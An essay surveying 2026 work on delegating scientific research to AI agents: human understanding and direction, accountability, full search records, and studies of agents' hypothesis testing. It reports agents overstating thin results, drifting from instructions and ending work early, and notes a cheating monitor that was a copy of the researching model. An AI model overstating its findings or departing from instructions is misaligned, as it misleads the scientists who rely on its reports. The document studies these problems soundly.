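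Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, shares this worry and compares AI-generated theories to the moves of chess engines. Grandmasters trust an engine's moves because the engine wins, even when they can't explain the moves. Scientists could use such theories to make accurate predictions, but would struggle to extend them or notice where they fail, and might need AI to explain them too. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* adds that AI systems may express their findings in concepts that don't match any of ours. All of these arguments are about what could happen.

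### The test, applied to one project

Heidari and Mohseni turn their aim into a two-part test. Under the first part, human understanding, researchers may delegate a task only when scientists as a community could still, on their own, make sense of the claims that result, argue for them and challenge them, and would not lose the skills this takes. The second, human direction, requires that accountable people keep the judgments about which questions matter and what findings mean for human ends. Funders, patients and others with a stake in the research decide its goals and uses, while researchers decide about hypotheses, methods and evidence.

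Suppose that the agronomist from the fertiliser trial now has agents that are better than she is at every part of her job.

AI agents can read everything published on wheat and propose a thousand treatments. A researcher chooses which to pursue, within the priorities that farmers and funders have set. Nobody can see whether she chose a treatment or just took the first one on the agents' list, so Heidari and Mohseni propose requirements that other people can check. A named researcher has to answer for the question, give reasons for it and have real authority to reject the agents' proposals. In her paper, she would also separate the references she has read and understood from those she has only consulted.

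Agents may suggest a method and criticise hers. They might propose replacing the paired plots with a statistical model of how soil varies across the field. She may adopt the model once she understands it well enough to judge whether it suits her field. If the model assumes that soil changes gradually, but one corner of her field floods, she has to know about that assumption to see why the model could mislead her. Adopting the model only because the agents chose it would fail the test, however good they are at choosing methods.

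A researcher can hand over the tasks that add little to her understanding, such as weighing grain or counting plants in drone photographs. But if she also spends a season among farmers to learn why they distrust new fertilisers, her relationship with them is the method, as it is in ethnography, and sending an agent in her place would change the research.

She can delegate most freely in validation. Agents can rerun her analysis, compare every yield with the field records and correct a mislabelled axis. But if they find that someone swapped the treatments in one block, and the correction halves the effect, she can't defend the result unless she understands what went wrong and why the correction is right.

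The researcher keeps the final say on interpretation. If the fertiliser helped only in dry plots, agents can suggest why, but she should form her own explanation first, because seeing theirs may sway her. Whether farmers should use a fertiliser that also pollutes a river is partly a question of values, so she shares that decision with the people it affects.

Her doctoral students face stricter rules. They would do the skill-building parts of each phase without AI until senior colleagues judge them competent. Heidari and Mohseni support this precaution with experiments on learning.

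Each field can adapt these defaults and use the two-part test to settle disputes about them. Some delegated search is acceptable under the test. Wen and colleagues' study largely passes because the researchers came to understand their agents' methods, although it is less clear that the community would keep the skills if every laboratory worked this way. Chen and colleagues' 1,601 methods are a harder case because nobody has time to understand them all.

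### Verified and understood findings

Heidari and Mohseni accept that no community can understand everything, and propose keeping track of what it does understand. A verified finding is a claim that researchers have checked for correctness by methods their community accepts, such as replication or formal proof. It becomes an understood finding when members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it. Replication shows only that a result is robust, and a proof checker shows only that a formal statement follows, if the checker works and the formal version captures what the mathematician meant.

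Their clearest example comes from October 2026, when OpenAI released a large set of results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, many with proofs that a computer can check. Someone who follows such a proof line by line may learn that a theorem is true without learning why.

If agents verify findings faster than people can study them, the share of findings that people understand falls, even as the number they understand grows. Suppose researchers in a field can come to understand 100 findings a year, and agents verify 100 in the first year, 200 in the second and 400 in the third. Researchers understand all 100 findings after the first year, but only 300 of 700, or 43 per cent, after the third.

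Heidari and Mohseni propose four rules for managing this gap: labelling, dependence, building understanding and priority. If agents found that a trace of some mineral raised wheat yields at twenty sites, and nobody knew why, the labelling rule would require the paper reporting the result to include a statement of whether any person can explain it. Under the dependence rule, a team that later designed an irrigation scheme around the mineral would have to say that the scheme relies on an unexplained finding. To build understanding, funders would pay researchers to look for the mechanism, and universities would credit this work as research. The priority rule would put such work first where failure would be costly or hard to reverse, where many other findings depend on the result, or where it bears on what people should pursue. The mineral would get higher priority if it might accumulate in the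 soil for decades.

The dependence rule is probably the most useful of these. An author can follow it by adding one sentence, and without that sentence a reader three papers later can't know that nobody can explain the original result. Labels are harder to get right. A reviewer can catch a false label by asking the author to explain the finding. But a label is either yes or no, and Heidari and Mohseni themselves say that understanding is a matter of degree. People can also feel that they understand something when they don't.

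### Objections and replies

Scientists have always relied on colleagues' understanding and given up some of their own. Few physicists can derive the results that their instruments rely on, and few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni argue that AI is different because, when one person stopped doing a task in the past, the understanding usually passed to somebody else, such as a specialist or a toolmaker, whom others could question. An agent can take over a task without anyone still understanding how it is done. Earlier tools also automated single steps and left people to judge the results, whereas agents can do the judging too.

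One example is the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions share a colour. Appel and Haken published a proof in 1977 that relied on a computer to check more cases than any person could. Mathematicians argued over whether this was a proof, but came to accept it partly because people had designed the strategy and could understand the program.

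This reply holds because it identifies a real difference between a colleague and an agent. It also answers Ortmann, at least for anyone who wants understanding as well as reliable answers. But it counts only against searches whose results nobody studies, since people can recover the understanding by studying the results, as Wen and colleagues did.

A different objection is that the community need not be human. If AI systems can explain and criticise scientific claims, their understanding could count as part of scientific understanding. Heidari and Mohseni answer that understanding serves a society's ends only if members of that society have it. They accept that communities have changed whom they admit before, and may one day admit AI systems. For now, these systems have no reputation at stake when they make claims, and colleagues can't sanction them.

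Half of this reply will persuade only people who already agree that science aims at *human* understanding. The better half is that people need a check that doesn't rest wholly on AI systems as long as they can't independently confirm that those systems are reliable and share their aims. Chen and colleagues' check for cheating was not independent in this way, because the monitor was another copy of the model that did the research. Heidari and Mohseni concede that this reason would be weaker if developers solved alignment and could prove it.

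Heidari and Mohseni consider an AI that knows our values perfectly and could choose better research questions than we do. They compare its choice to a perfect election forecast, which could not replace the vote because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. Deliberating about research priorities matters in a similar way, because people partly work out their values by arguing about them. This is convincing for large decisions, such as how to divide funding between cancer and crops. It matters less for most research, where a small panel or a single professor picks the question and there is no public deliberation for an AI to bypass. Heidari and Mohseni want more inclusive deliberation about priorities, and would let people delegate many routine choices.

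A harder objection to answer is that delay can also lead to deaths. Heidari and Mohseni reply that their framework doesn't hold back treatments. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works, and they still use lithium that way. If trials show that a drug found by an agent works, patients can have it while researchers look for the mechanism. They add that using something nobody understands has its own drawbacks, because people are less able to anticipate or correct the consequences.

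The test applies to the search for new treatments as well as to existing ones, and it would slow that search. A person would have to choose among the candidates, learn the method and interpret the results, even though by assumption the agents would do all of this better. If a drug could prevent 1 per cent of the 1.4 million annual deaths from liver fibrosis, a one-year delay caused by these steps would lead to about 14,000 preventable deaths.

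For such cases, Heidari and Mohseni offer an urgent-need track, on which researchers may hand investigation and interpretation wholly to AI and leave understanding for later. They set four conditions:

- The stakes are exceptional.
- Stakeholders or their legitimate representatives agree to it through a democratic process.
- The researchers disclose it.
- The results get priority for later explanation.

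Humans still direct the research throughout. Much depends on what counts as exceptional. If liver fibrosis qualifies, so do several other diseases, and the exception would cover a lot of medical research. If it doesn't, the delays under the framework will lead to deaths. Heidari and Mohseni admit that their replies don't remove the cost entirely, since money spent explaining results that already work can't be spent finding new ones. They think understanding is worth the money, but they don't say how much delay would be too much.

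### Who answers for the agent's work

If humans are to direct research, somebody must be accountable for it. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that agents can't be authors because they can't bear moral responsibility for their contributions. The scientists who use agents must oversee them, disclose what the agents did and answer questions from colleagues and the public. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) argues that "my AI did it" is unlikely ever to excuse botched research.

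Naming someone responsible for an AI agent's work is much easier than giving that person control over it. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* warns of a "responsibility gap", in which no person is clearly responsible when an agent's errors cause harm. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) holds researchers responsible for their results, yet finds that the recorded steps of complex agent systems are too extensive for people to review. A researcher who cannot review those steps can take the blame for an error but has little chance of preventing it. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) points out that someone can be "in the loop" without understanding the system or being able to influence it.

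Astronomers have proposed a more demanding standard. *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (2026) says that to own a result, researchers must understand how they got it, be able to explain and defend it, and judge whether it is correct, which takes more than spot-checking. Peiris (2026), in *Large language models are not the problem*, wants the same of all authors, whatever tools they used. Her team lets AI help write code, then tests the code against known cases, reviews it and stores a fixed version that anyone can inspect. She worries about systems that design, run and write up whole projects with so little oversight that nobody fully understands the reasoning.

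Heidari and Mohseni would enforce this by questioning people, since nobody can reliably observe how they worked. Students would perform analyses live in examinations, and researchers would defend their work in job talks, before grant panels and in replies to reviewers. Replies to reviewers are a weak test, because an agent can draft them. Live questioning is much better, but researchers never face it for most papers.

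Their own paper is a good case for applying this standard. Heidari wrote the thesis, outline, recommendations and first draft without AI. Claude, Anthropic's model, then identified four of the main objections, suggested the wording of the two-part test and the definition of understanding, and drafted the reply about admitting AI to the scientific community from points Heidari supplied. Under the standard, this is acceptable if the two of them can defend every claim without Claude's help. A reader can't tell from the text whether they can, but could ask them.

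### Hogg on interpretation

Natalie Hogg, a postdoctoral astronomer at Cambridge who used agents almost daily for eight months, takes a stricter position in *Agentic research is oxymoronic* (2026). She finds agents useful for debugging and other "grunt work", but she rejects papers in which an agent has interpreted the results, because she thinks interpretation is part of what makes something research.

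She imagines an astronomer who measures the Hubble parameter, which describes how fast the universe expands, and posts a single page with a name, an affiliation and the number with its error bars. Nobody would accept this as a reasonable contribution to the literature. The researcher still has to relate the number to other measurements and past knowledge, and let others criticise that interpretation.

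She thinks keeping a human in the loop doesn't help. People can delegate a computation because they can verify the answer, but there is no ground truth to check an interpretation against, and anyone who questions an interpretation is already interpreting. So an operator who can interpret the result should do it, and one who is unable to can't honestly take responsibility for what the agent wrote.

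Hogg also appeals to a definition of research in the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), which calls human input "inherent to creativity". This adds little to the argument, because the manual is a guide to collecting statistics, and the phrase comes from a passage about why routine changes to products don't count as research and development, not about whether an agent may interpret data.

Her dilemma is a better argument, but people who delegate can answer it with her own premise that questioning an interpretation is itself interpreting. On that premise, a researcher who works through an agent's interpretation, compares it with rival explanations and rejects part of it has interpreted the result. It doesn't follow that the researcher should also have written the first interpretation. Supervisors regularly judge their students' interpretations of data and share responsibility for the papers.

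People can often test an interpretation as well, as the agronomist could by trying her fertiliser on nitrogen-rich soil.

*AI Agents as a Research Team* (2026) describes such a project in stellar spectroscopy, the study of stars through the spectrum of their light. The agents noticed that a magnesium signal in cool stars changed direction where a steady trend might be expected, and one agent challenged how the signal had been interpreted. The human researchers decided to keep the measurement and explain what comparison would show whether it was physically sound. They clearly did some of the interpreting, though this is a single case reported by the people who ran the project.

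Even some of the strongest supporters of AI in research would not delegate interpretation. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) leaves it to people to frame meaningful questions and recognise what a result means. *The Agentification of Scientific Research* (2026) proposes automating repetitive work so that people have more time for judgment and interpretation.

The answer to Hogg fails if the operator simply approves what the agent wrote. Safdar and Saadeldin came close to doing this when they left their agent to interpret each experiment.

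Hogg fears "deliteration", in which papers without human interpretation fill the literature until astronomers stop trusting it and one another. A few months earlier, Peiris blamed the flood of thin papers on a system that has rewarded volume since long before language models. Gianfranco Bertone is more hopeful. According to the University of Amsterdam's *AI can help scientists publish less* (2026), he thinks AI could give scientists back some of the time they need for reflection and difficult work.

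Hogg wants to change the incentives too, with contracts of at least four or five years for young researchers. In the meantime, she wants journals to require authors to declare that they did all the interpretation themselves. Nobody can check such a declaration, which is the problem Heidari and Mohseni identify. Her other proposal is easier to enforce. Authors would publish all the data and results from an investigation, so that others could see how they reached their interpretation.

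## The case for keeping people informed through full records of the search

In 1963 the biologist Peter Medawar gave a radio talk called "Is the scientific paper a fraud?" He argued that papers misrepresent how scientists think, not that scientists invent their results. A typical paper presents its results as though the author had no idea what to expect, and only then discusses what they might mean. Medawar argued that scientists actually start with an expectation, which determines what is worth observing, so he wanted papers to put the discussion first.

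Papers also leave out most of what failed. Laboratory notebooks preserve more of it, because researchers write in them before they know which experiments will matter. In 1913 Robert Millikan published measurements of the electron's charge from 58 oil drops and said these were all the drops he had studied over 60 consecutive days. When the historian Gerald Holton examined the notebooks in the 1970s, he found many more drops, along with Millikan's remarks on which ones looked good enough to publish. The omissions barely changed Millikan's answer, but readers could not have known that from the paper.

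Supporters of full records think that delegated search makes this gap more serious but also easier to close. A researcher who does her own experiments remembers much of what her paper leaves out, and colleagues can ask her about it. If an agent does the experiments and only the result survives, nobody remembers the rest. On this view, people lose understanding mainly because the record of the search is discarded, rather than because an agent did the searching. An agent's instructions, code, outputs and stated reasons are already text, so they are easy to keep. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that laboratories could store all of this, at least temporarily, and check it for incompetence or fraud.

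Current practice falls short of full records. In their survey of research agents, Ding and colleagues found more evidence about whether systems completed their tasks than about how the systems selected their results or what traces they left.

### A record that keeps the failures

The most detailed design for such a record is the Agent-Native Research Artifact, which Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Last Human-Written Paper* as a replacement for the scientific paper. They argue that when researchers turn their work into a story, they drop the failures and omit details that anyone repeating the work would need. Liu and colleagues found that 23 machine-learning papers fully specified only 45.4 per cent of the 8,921 requirements that experts had drawn up for reproducing them.

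The artifact is a folder of files in four layers:

- The cognitive layer holds the problem, the claims, what would refute each claim, and the plan for testing it.
- The physical layer holds the code and its settings, with reasons for the settings.
- The exploration graph holds the history of the search, including the branches that led nowhere.
- The evidence layer holds the raw outputs.

Each claim links to the experiment that tests it, and each experiment links to its output, so a reader who doubts a number can trace its source. The results are in a separate layer, so someone can hide them from an agent trying to reproduce the work, which stops it from copying the expected answer.

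The exploration graph has five kinds of node. For the agronomist's fertiliser trial, they might look like this:

| Node | What it holds | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | What the search is trying to find out | Does the fertiliser work by supplying nitrogen? |
| Decision | The choice, the alternatives and the evidence for it | Pair neighbouring plots instead of comparing two fields, because drainage differs between the fields |
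| Experiment | The result and the claim it bears on | The treated plot yielded more in 16 of 20 pairs |
| Dead end | The hypothesis, how it failed and the lesson | A double dose should double the gain, but it scorched the seedlings, so test smaller increases |
| Pivot | What prompted a change of direction, and why | Only dry plots gained, so study how the soil holds water |

Liu and colleagues kept a record of this kind for their own project. One of its dead ends comes from a test of how well agents could answer questions about past failures. Accuracy had fallen after the team added material to the records, and an agent suggested cutting some of the code. In plain words, the entry reads:

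- **Node:** N50, dead end, 14 March 2026
- **Origin:** suggested by the AI
- **Hypothesis:** With less routine code in the records, accuracy on questions about failures will recover to about 80 per cent.
- **How it failed:** The code shrank by about two-thirds, but accuracy stayed at 57.5 per cent. Other added material was still getting in the way.
- **Lesson:** Even 200 or so extra lines in the code folder can be enough to make agents miss the failures.

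This is far more useful than the terse notes in the log of Shin's forecasting agent. A reader of N50 learns what the team expected, what happened and what the team concluded, and could dispute the conclusion.

The origin tag records whether the researcher proposed the step, the AI suggested it, the AI carried it out, or the researcher revised an AI suggestion. A suggestion from the AI keeps its tag until the researcher explicitly confirms it. Tags like these would make it easier to check whether a person directed a project, as Heidari and Mohseni require. But a researcher can confirm a suggestion by typing "yes", so a tag can't show how much thought went into the confirmation.

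The team's record also contains history that its paper leaves out, which is the kind of tidying Medawar described. The paper presents the four layers as answers to four fundamental needs of anyone using research. According to the record, the team first settled on three layers, and considered and rejected a version with four.

A more consequential difference affects the paper's main evidence that failures are expensive, an analysis of 24,008 agent runs in which failed runs accounted for 90.2 per cent of the cost. The paper says these runs were on RE-Bench, a benchmark with seven research tasks, but the entry in the record lists 228 tasks. Readers need to know which is right before they apply the 90.2 per cent figure to research, and without the record they would have no reason to question the paper's description.

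### Recording in the background

Somebody has to fill in all these fields. Liu and colleagues think earlier schemes failed because they gave researchers extra paperwork and no reward. Journals of negative results asked people to write up experiments that hadn't worked. Registered reports required a detailed study plan, which a journal reviews before anyone knows the results. Hundreds of journals now accept registered reports, so "failed" is too strong for them, but they preserve the plan for a study and not the search that led to it.

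The alternative is a background recorder, the Live Research Manager, which consists of written instructions that a coding agent can load. It stays silent while the researcher and the agent work. At the end of each session, it does three things:

1. It scans the conversation, the outputs and the changes to the code for events that matter to the research.
2. It sorts each event by type, tags its origin and writes it into the right layer. Observations that don't fit yet go into a waiting area.
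3. It goes through the waiting area and promotes the observations that the researcher seems to have settled.

The recorder treats an observation as settled if the researcher has endorsed it, if an experiment has decided the matter and the researcher has commented on the result, or if later work depends on it. An observation also counts as settled if the researcher has changed the subject, left no question open and not returned to it within five turns of conversation. When two observations conflict, the recorder keeps both and lets the researcher choose.

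Changing the subject is a poor sign that someone has made up their mind, since people also drop a topic when they are tired or forget it. Most of the signs also require a researcher to take part in the conversation. In an overnight run of autoresearch, nobody endorses or comments on anything, so the recorder could collect the agent's edits and scores but would find few signs of what a person had concluded.

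The recorder also condenses what it finds. Liu and colleagues want entries without hedges or connecting prose, so that agents can read them efficiently. This is probably a mistake when the reader is a person, because a researcher's "I'm not sure this was a fair test" may be the most useful remark in the session.

Recording takes little effort only when the work happens on a computer. If one corner of the agronomist's field floods, the record will omit the flood unless she types it in. Liu and colleagues have tested their design only in machine learning, and they exclude laboratory work until somebody digitises the underlying record.

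They also offer a tool that converts existing papers into the new format, but it can't recover failures missing from the original paper. The tool's instructions forbid invention but require at least one dead end in every record. An agent converting a paper that reports no failures would have trouble following both rules.

### Keeping the scientist between tests

A record can also help people during a search. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests one hypothesis per round. Before each round, an agent proposes several hypotheses, each with a justification and a plan. The scientist accepts or edits one, asks for others, or writes a new one. A "director" agent then tests the hypothesis without further approval, sending tasks to other agents that write code or search the literature.

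After each round, the system updates a memory report in ordinary English. One agent merges the new findings into the old report, keeping every detail. A second marks passages that could be shorter and rates the risk that shortening them would lose something important, and a third makes only the low-risk cuts. The system also saves its full state after every task, along with the code and data, so the scientist can read the short report and trace anything odd back to the step it came from.

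In one case study, a computational biologist used the system to study immune cells in which other researchers had switched off genes one at a time and measured how the other genes responded. In round 2, the agent tested whether the genes thought to cause autoimmune disease influence more genes than their neighbours on the chromosome do, and found that they don't. By round 5, it had proposed that "relay genes", which respond to many genes and influence many others, are more often associated with autoimmune disease. The data supported this, with an odds ratio of 2.9, or 2.4 in a later check with fixed lists of disease genes.

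Someone who received only the later result might try to use it to pick out the harmful gene from a group of neighbours. The failure in round 2 is a reason not to, and Queen and colleagues say that relay status doesn't identify the gene responsible. Knowing where a finding stops applying is a large part of understanding it, and here that knowledge came from the round 2 failure.

The scientists in these studies had to intervene often. An economist studying home insurance in Florida repeatedly stopped the agent from making causal claims that a descriptive study couldn't support. The biologist compared the work to supervising an early-stage graduate student. An astronomer, whose project ran to 16 rounds and 190 versions of a model, thought it helped to leave the agent alone within each round, because constant requests for approval are tiring.

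In one task, agents built models to predict the effects of protein mutations. The model from a run steered by a scientist did slightly better than the model from a run in which the agents chose their own hypotheses. Its predictions had a median correlation of 0.551 with the measured effects, compared with 0.531 for the other model, and it did better on 134 of 217 sets of measurements. There was only one run of each kind, so it's hard to know how much of the difference was due to the scientist. But the result suggests that keeping a person informed and involved needn't make the final product worse.

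### A history that nobody overwrites

Luo (2026), in *XScientist*, focuses more on projects that run for weeks and pass from one agent or person to another. His system borrows from Git, the software programmers use to keep every version of their code. It stores hypotheses, attempts, observations, claims and reviews as separate objects, and takes permanent snapshots as the work proceeds. Nobody can edit an old object through the system, so a researcher or agent corrects a mistake by adding a new object and marking it as superseding the old one.

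If two branches of the search reach incompatible conclusions, XScientist can keep both and record the contradiction. A later agent can also start again from any recorded experiment, including one that an earlier agent abandoned. This history lets whoever comes next continue the work, whereas DiscoveryAgent lets a scientist make choices at regular points.

Luo tested whether the system detects damaged records. He made 120 faulty copies of 20 records, for example by altering a score or deleting code, and the system's checks caught all of them. Ordinary Git and a simple comparison of file contents also caught them all. The advantage of Luo's system is that it can identify which link or value is wrong instead of only listing the files that changed, though he didn't test whether this helps reviewers.

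These checks show only that a record is consistent. As Luo points out, someone who controls all the files could make up a false history in which everything matches. The system also can't recover unrecorded experiments. For example, it couldn't recover the drops Millikan left out if he had never written them down.

### What a log makes transparent

Even an accurate and complete log leaves some things hidden. Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, or what the procedure as a whole does. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data.

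A good record can provide all three for an individual experiment. The reader can learn the method from its description, inspect the code and look at the saved outputs. But run transparency requires a record of what the machine did, and an agent's account of what it intended can't replace that. In the overnight run on the rented machine, the agent's notes didn't show that the linter had changed a setting, but a copy of the training file saved at the time of each run would have.

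A log provides much less information about how the agent chose its experiments. People can see the order of the tests and read the agent's stated reason for each, but they can't see the procedure the model used to choose them, because nobody knows how to state it. Functional transparency is therefore missing for the part of the search that used to depend on the researcher's judgment.

Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, thinks science can manage without inspecting the inner workings of AI agents. Nobody can inspect a human scientist's neurons either, and people accept a colleague's explanation because the colleague is accountable for it. Agents aren't accountable, so Mo would rely on automatically recorded workflows that show which data support which conclusion.

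A full record of the search is useful for judging whether a result holds, because that depends on the evidence and on how many things the agent tried, and a log can contain both. It is less useful for learning why the agent expected an idea to work. The agent's stated reason can still be useful, because a researcher can test it like any other explanation, and it could be correct even if it played no part in the agent's choice.

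### What scientists want to check and keep

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) asked scientists what they need to know from AI agents. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, from November 2026, reports interviews with 17 researchers in the natural, applied and social sciences. They came from a network that Ai2 had built through earlier surveys, so their answers are better evidence of the range of concerns than of how common each one is.

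Many of them wanted to hand over tedious work, such as processing large datasets, writing code and documenting experimental procedures. Their wish to hand over documentation fits Liu and colleagues' view that researchers dislike keeping records and would gladly let software do it.

Ai2 grouped the scientists' requirements for trusting an agent into five categories: validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Several already checked AI answers against the original publications. They worried about subtle errors in confident answers and about tools that find only the studies supporting a favoured hypothesis. Ai2 concludes that researchers may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the method they asked for, and which files it opened.

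A researcher can answer most of these questions from a log. Omitted sources are harder to detect, because the log lists the sources the agent found, not the ones it missed. She can notice that the agent's search terms were one-sided only if she knows what else there was to find.

Full records also put privacy at risk. A record that keeps every prompt and output will also keep confidential data about patients or interview subjects, and the risk grows as more people can read it. Liu and colleagues haven't yet built the access controls that would let a team share part of an exploration graph and withhold the rest.

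*From Overload to Insights* (2026), a study of agents that help scientists analyse complex data, found similar preferences. Participants were willing to rely on an agent that cited its sources, explained what it was doing and let them intervene. Because the code would directly affect their results, they valued seeing the agent's plan before it wrote any, which a record provided only at the end would not have allowed.

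A record can't preserve everything Ai2's interviewees wanted to keep. An early-career biologist limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach future students. Another researcher asked whether a correct result was enough if the person responsible for it had learned nothing. That person could learn from a full record, but only by studying it.

### Records that nobody can read

The main objection to this approach is that a complete record doesn't inform people if it is too long for them to read. Chen and colleagues' agents wrote more papers than any person could inspect. Queen and colleagues say a scientist might have to review millions of lines of logs and code before every decision. Liu and colleagues designed their artifact mainly for agents, "not to be read, but to be operated". Entry N50 suggests that even agents overlook failures when a record contains too much other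 material.

Better labels help only up to a point. Rogers, Akbaba and colleagues (2026) spent several years trying to make their own design work open to outsiders. In *Reflections on Traceability for Visualization Research*, they warn that sketches, transcripts and code may make sense only to the person who recorded them. They propose that researchers annotate this material and assemble "threads", selections that show how a particular conclusion came about. Threads make a record much easier to follow, but assembling them brings back the work that the background recorder was supposed to remove. It also means that someone is again choosing what goes into the story. Readers can at least check that story against the rest of the material, which readers of Millikan's paper could not do.

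But people don't have to read everything. Mo proposes automatic checks on all of an agent's work, human inspection of a random sample and anything the checks flag, and full review of high-stakes claims. *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that review at the end is inadequate and that people should examine logs and code along the way, taking into account how fast agents work when deciding how much to examine.

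The more ambitious reply is that agents can read the record and answer questions about it. Queen and colleagues built "audit agents" that do this. A scientist can ask them which analysis supports a claim, where its code is, or why the project changed direction. One version can only read the record, so it can't alter the research. Another can rerun analyses and try new ones in a separate folder. In a small trial with four reviewers in each group, those with an audit agent found far more planted errors than those with only the paper and the code. The record still has to be well organised, because auditors sometimes missed a false figure when the true one was buried in a notebook or scattered across several files.

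How far people can rely on an audit agent's answers depends on what they ask. When a scientist asks what happened, the agent can point to a file she can open. But if she asks why the original agent chose an experiment, the audit agent can only repeat the recorded reason or guess. Unless she checks at least some of the answers, she is also relying on testimony again.

Still, testimony that people can question is much better than a bare result. Pritchard's child, who knows only that faulty wiring burned down the house, could come to understand the fire by asking how wires get hot and what was next to them. A scientist with a good record and an agent to search it can come to understand a finding in the same way, if she knows enough to ask useful questions and notice bad answers. In Queen and colleagues' trial, an audit agent told one reviewer that a number in the paper was wrong. The reviewer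 pointed to a figure that supported the number, and the agent conceded that it had confused two quantities. A reviewer who couldn't interpret the figure might well have reported an error that wasn't there.

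## Do agents test hypotheses soundly?

Researchers gain from delegating hypothesis tests to agents only if the agents' tests are good. An agent can run an experiment wrongly, for example by recording a crashed program as a low score. It can also draw the wrong conclusion from a properly run experiment, or do sound work on a question that nobody needed answered. Software can catch many errors in running an experiment, but spotting a bad inference or a pointless question usually takes someone who understands the research. How much people can safely delegate therefore depends on which of these mistakes agents tend to make.

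### Ignored evidence

Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents problems in eight scientific domains and recorded more than 25,000 runs. Some problems, such as simulating how a material melts, mostly require following a known procedure. Others require the agent to find out something hidden from it. In a simulated chemistry laboratory, for example, the agent has to work out which metal ions are in a solution by adding reagents, testing the colour of a flame, measuring acidity and watching for solids to form. The sample is small, so the agent must choose tests that distinguish between the remaining possibilities.

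For a selection of these runs, a language model labelled each step as a hypothesis, a test, evidence, a judgment, a change of belief or a commitment to an answer, and linked the steps that depended on one another. Suppose an agent guesses that the solution contains silver, adds chloride, sees no white solid and rules silver out. Its steps would form a chain from hypothesis to test to evidence to change of belief. Ríos-García and colleagues counted how many runs contained patterns like this, or their opposites:

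| What happened in the run | Share of runs |
| --- | --- |
| The agent never changed a belief | 71% |
| The agent obtained a result and carried on without using it | 68% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis and designed no test of it | 53% |
| The agent revised a belief because evidence went against it | 26% |
| The agent brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

The 68 per cent is the share of runs in which an agent ignored at least some evidence, not the share of evidence ignored. This happened more often in the procedural domains (82 per cent of runs), where an unused result may do no harm, than in the domains that called for hypotheses (60 per cent). Human scientists also ignore some of their results, and the study compares agents only with other agents. The untested hypotheses are more worrying, because they appeared in 63 per cent of runs in the domains where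 the task was to test hypotheses.

The labelling model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the three models tested, alongside GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B. In a check of 25 runs, its labels matched those of human experts about 96 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the experts matched each other, so the labels are probably good enough. The models' age is a bigger concern. All three date from 2024 or 2025, and companies have since released much stronger ones. But the better models among the three followed much the same reasoning pattern as the weaker ones, even though they proposed more hypotheses and gathered more evidence. That is some reason to think the problem won't disappear just because models improve.

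The team also had agents continue from an earlier run by inserting some of its steps into their conversations at the start. In the procedural domains, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to raise the success rate, while steps from failed runs made little difference. In the domains that required hypotheses, the opening steps of a successful run didn't help. Agents improved only when they were given all but the last one or two steps of the solution.

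Agents also succeeded inconsistently in these domains. In two of them, the chance that an agent would solve a problem on every attempt fell below 5 per cent within four to six attempts. For comparison, an agent that succeeds half the time would have about a 3 per cent chance of succeeding five times in a row.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that developers will have to change how they train models, because better software around the model won't be enough. In their analysis, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variation in success, and the surrounding software for 1.5 per cent. But they compared only two versions of that software, both simple loops that differ mainly in how the agent writes its requests to tools. *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026) describes a more elaborate system, in which a controller manages parallel agents and checks each stage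 of their work against a rubric. Ha agrees that autonomous agents consider too narrow a range of ideas, but finds that both the model and this kind of coordination matter.

### Good ideas, weak tests

Newer agents also reject hypotheses on very little evidence. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, one question per agent, and asked researchers who had written the original papers to review the agents' write-ups, a method they call shadow evaluation. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model's incoming data have drifted away from the kind it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and processors for experiments.

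The reviewers found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents also handled nearly all the engineering, which included repairing failing machines and running hundreds of experiments. Even so, the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures:

- The agents misjudged how good the work had to be. They relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the results as substantial findings.
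- They responded to criticism without imagination. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, and the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.
- They changed details when an approach failed, but never went back and started again.
- They managed time and money badly. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper.
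- They drifted from their instructions. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after 5, and both papers broke the page limit.

The agent working on a data drift detector considered and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours. With more than a hundred hours left, it decided to write a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. One reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

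If an agent tests six ideas, only one of which works, and its tests are as weak as the agronomist's trial with ten pairs of plots, it will probably reject the one that works. The agents also began with their most ambitious idea, so weak tests eliminated the most interesting possibilities first.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The agents also had to produce a paper and couldn't just report that they had failed. Members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, and they disclose this as a possible bias. When they repeated the data-drift project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, most of the failures happened again, although this agent found real data to test on and overspent, whereas the others had underspent.

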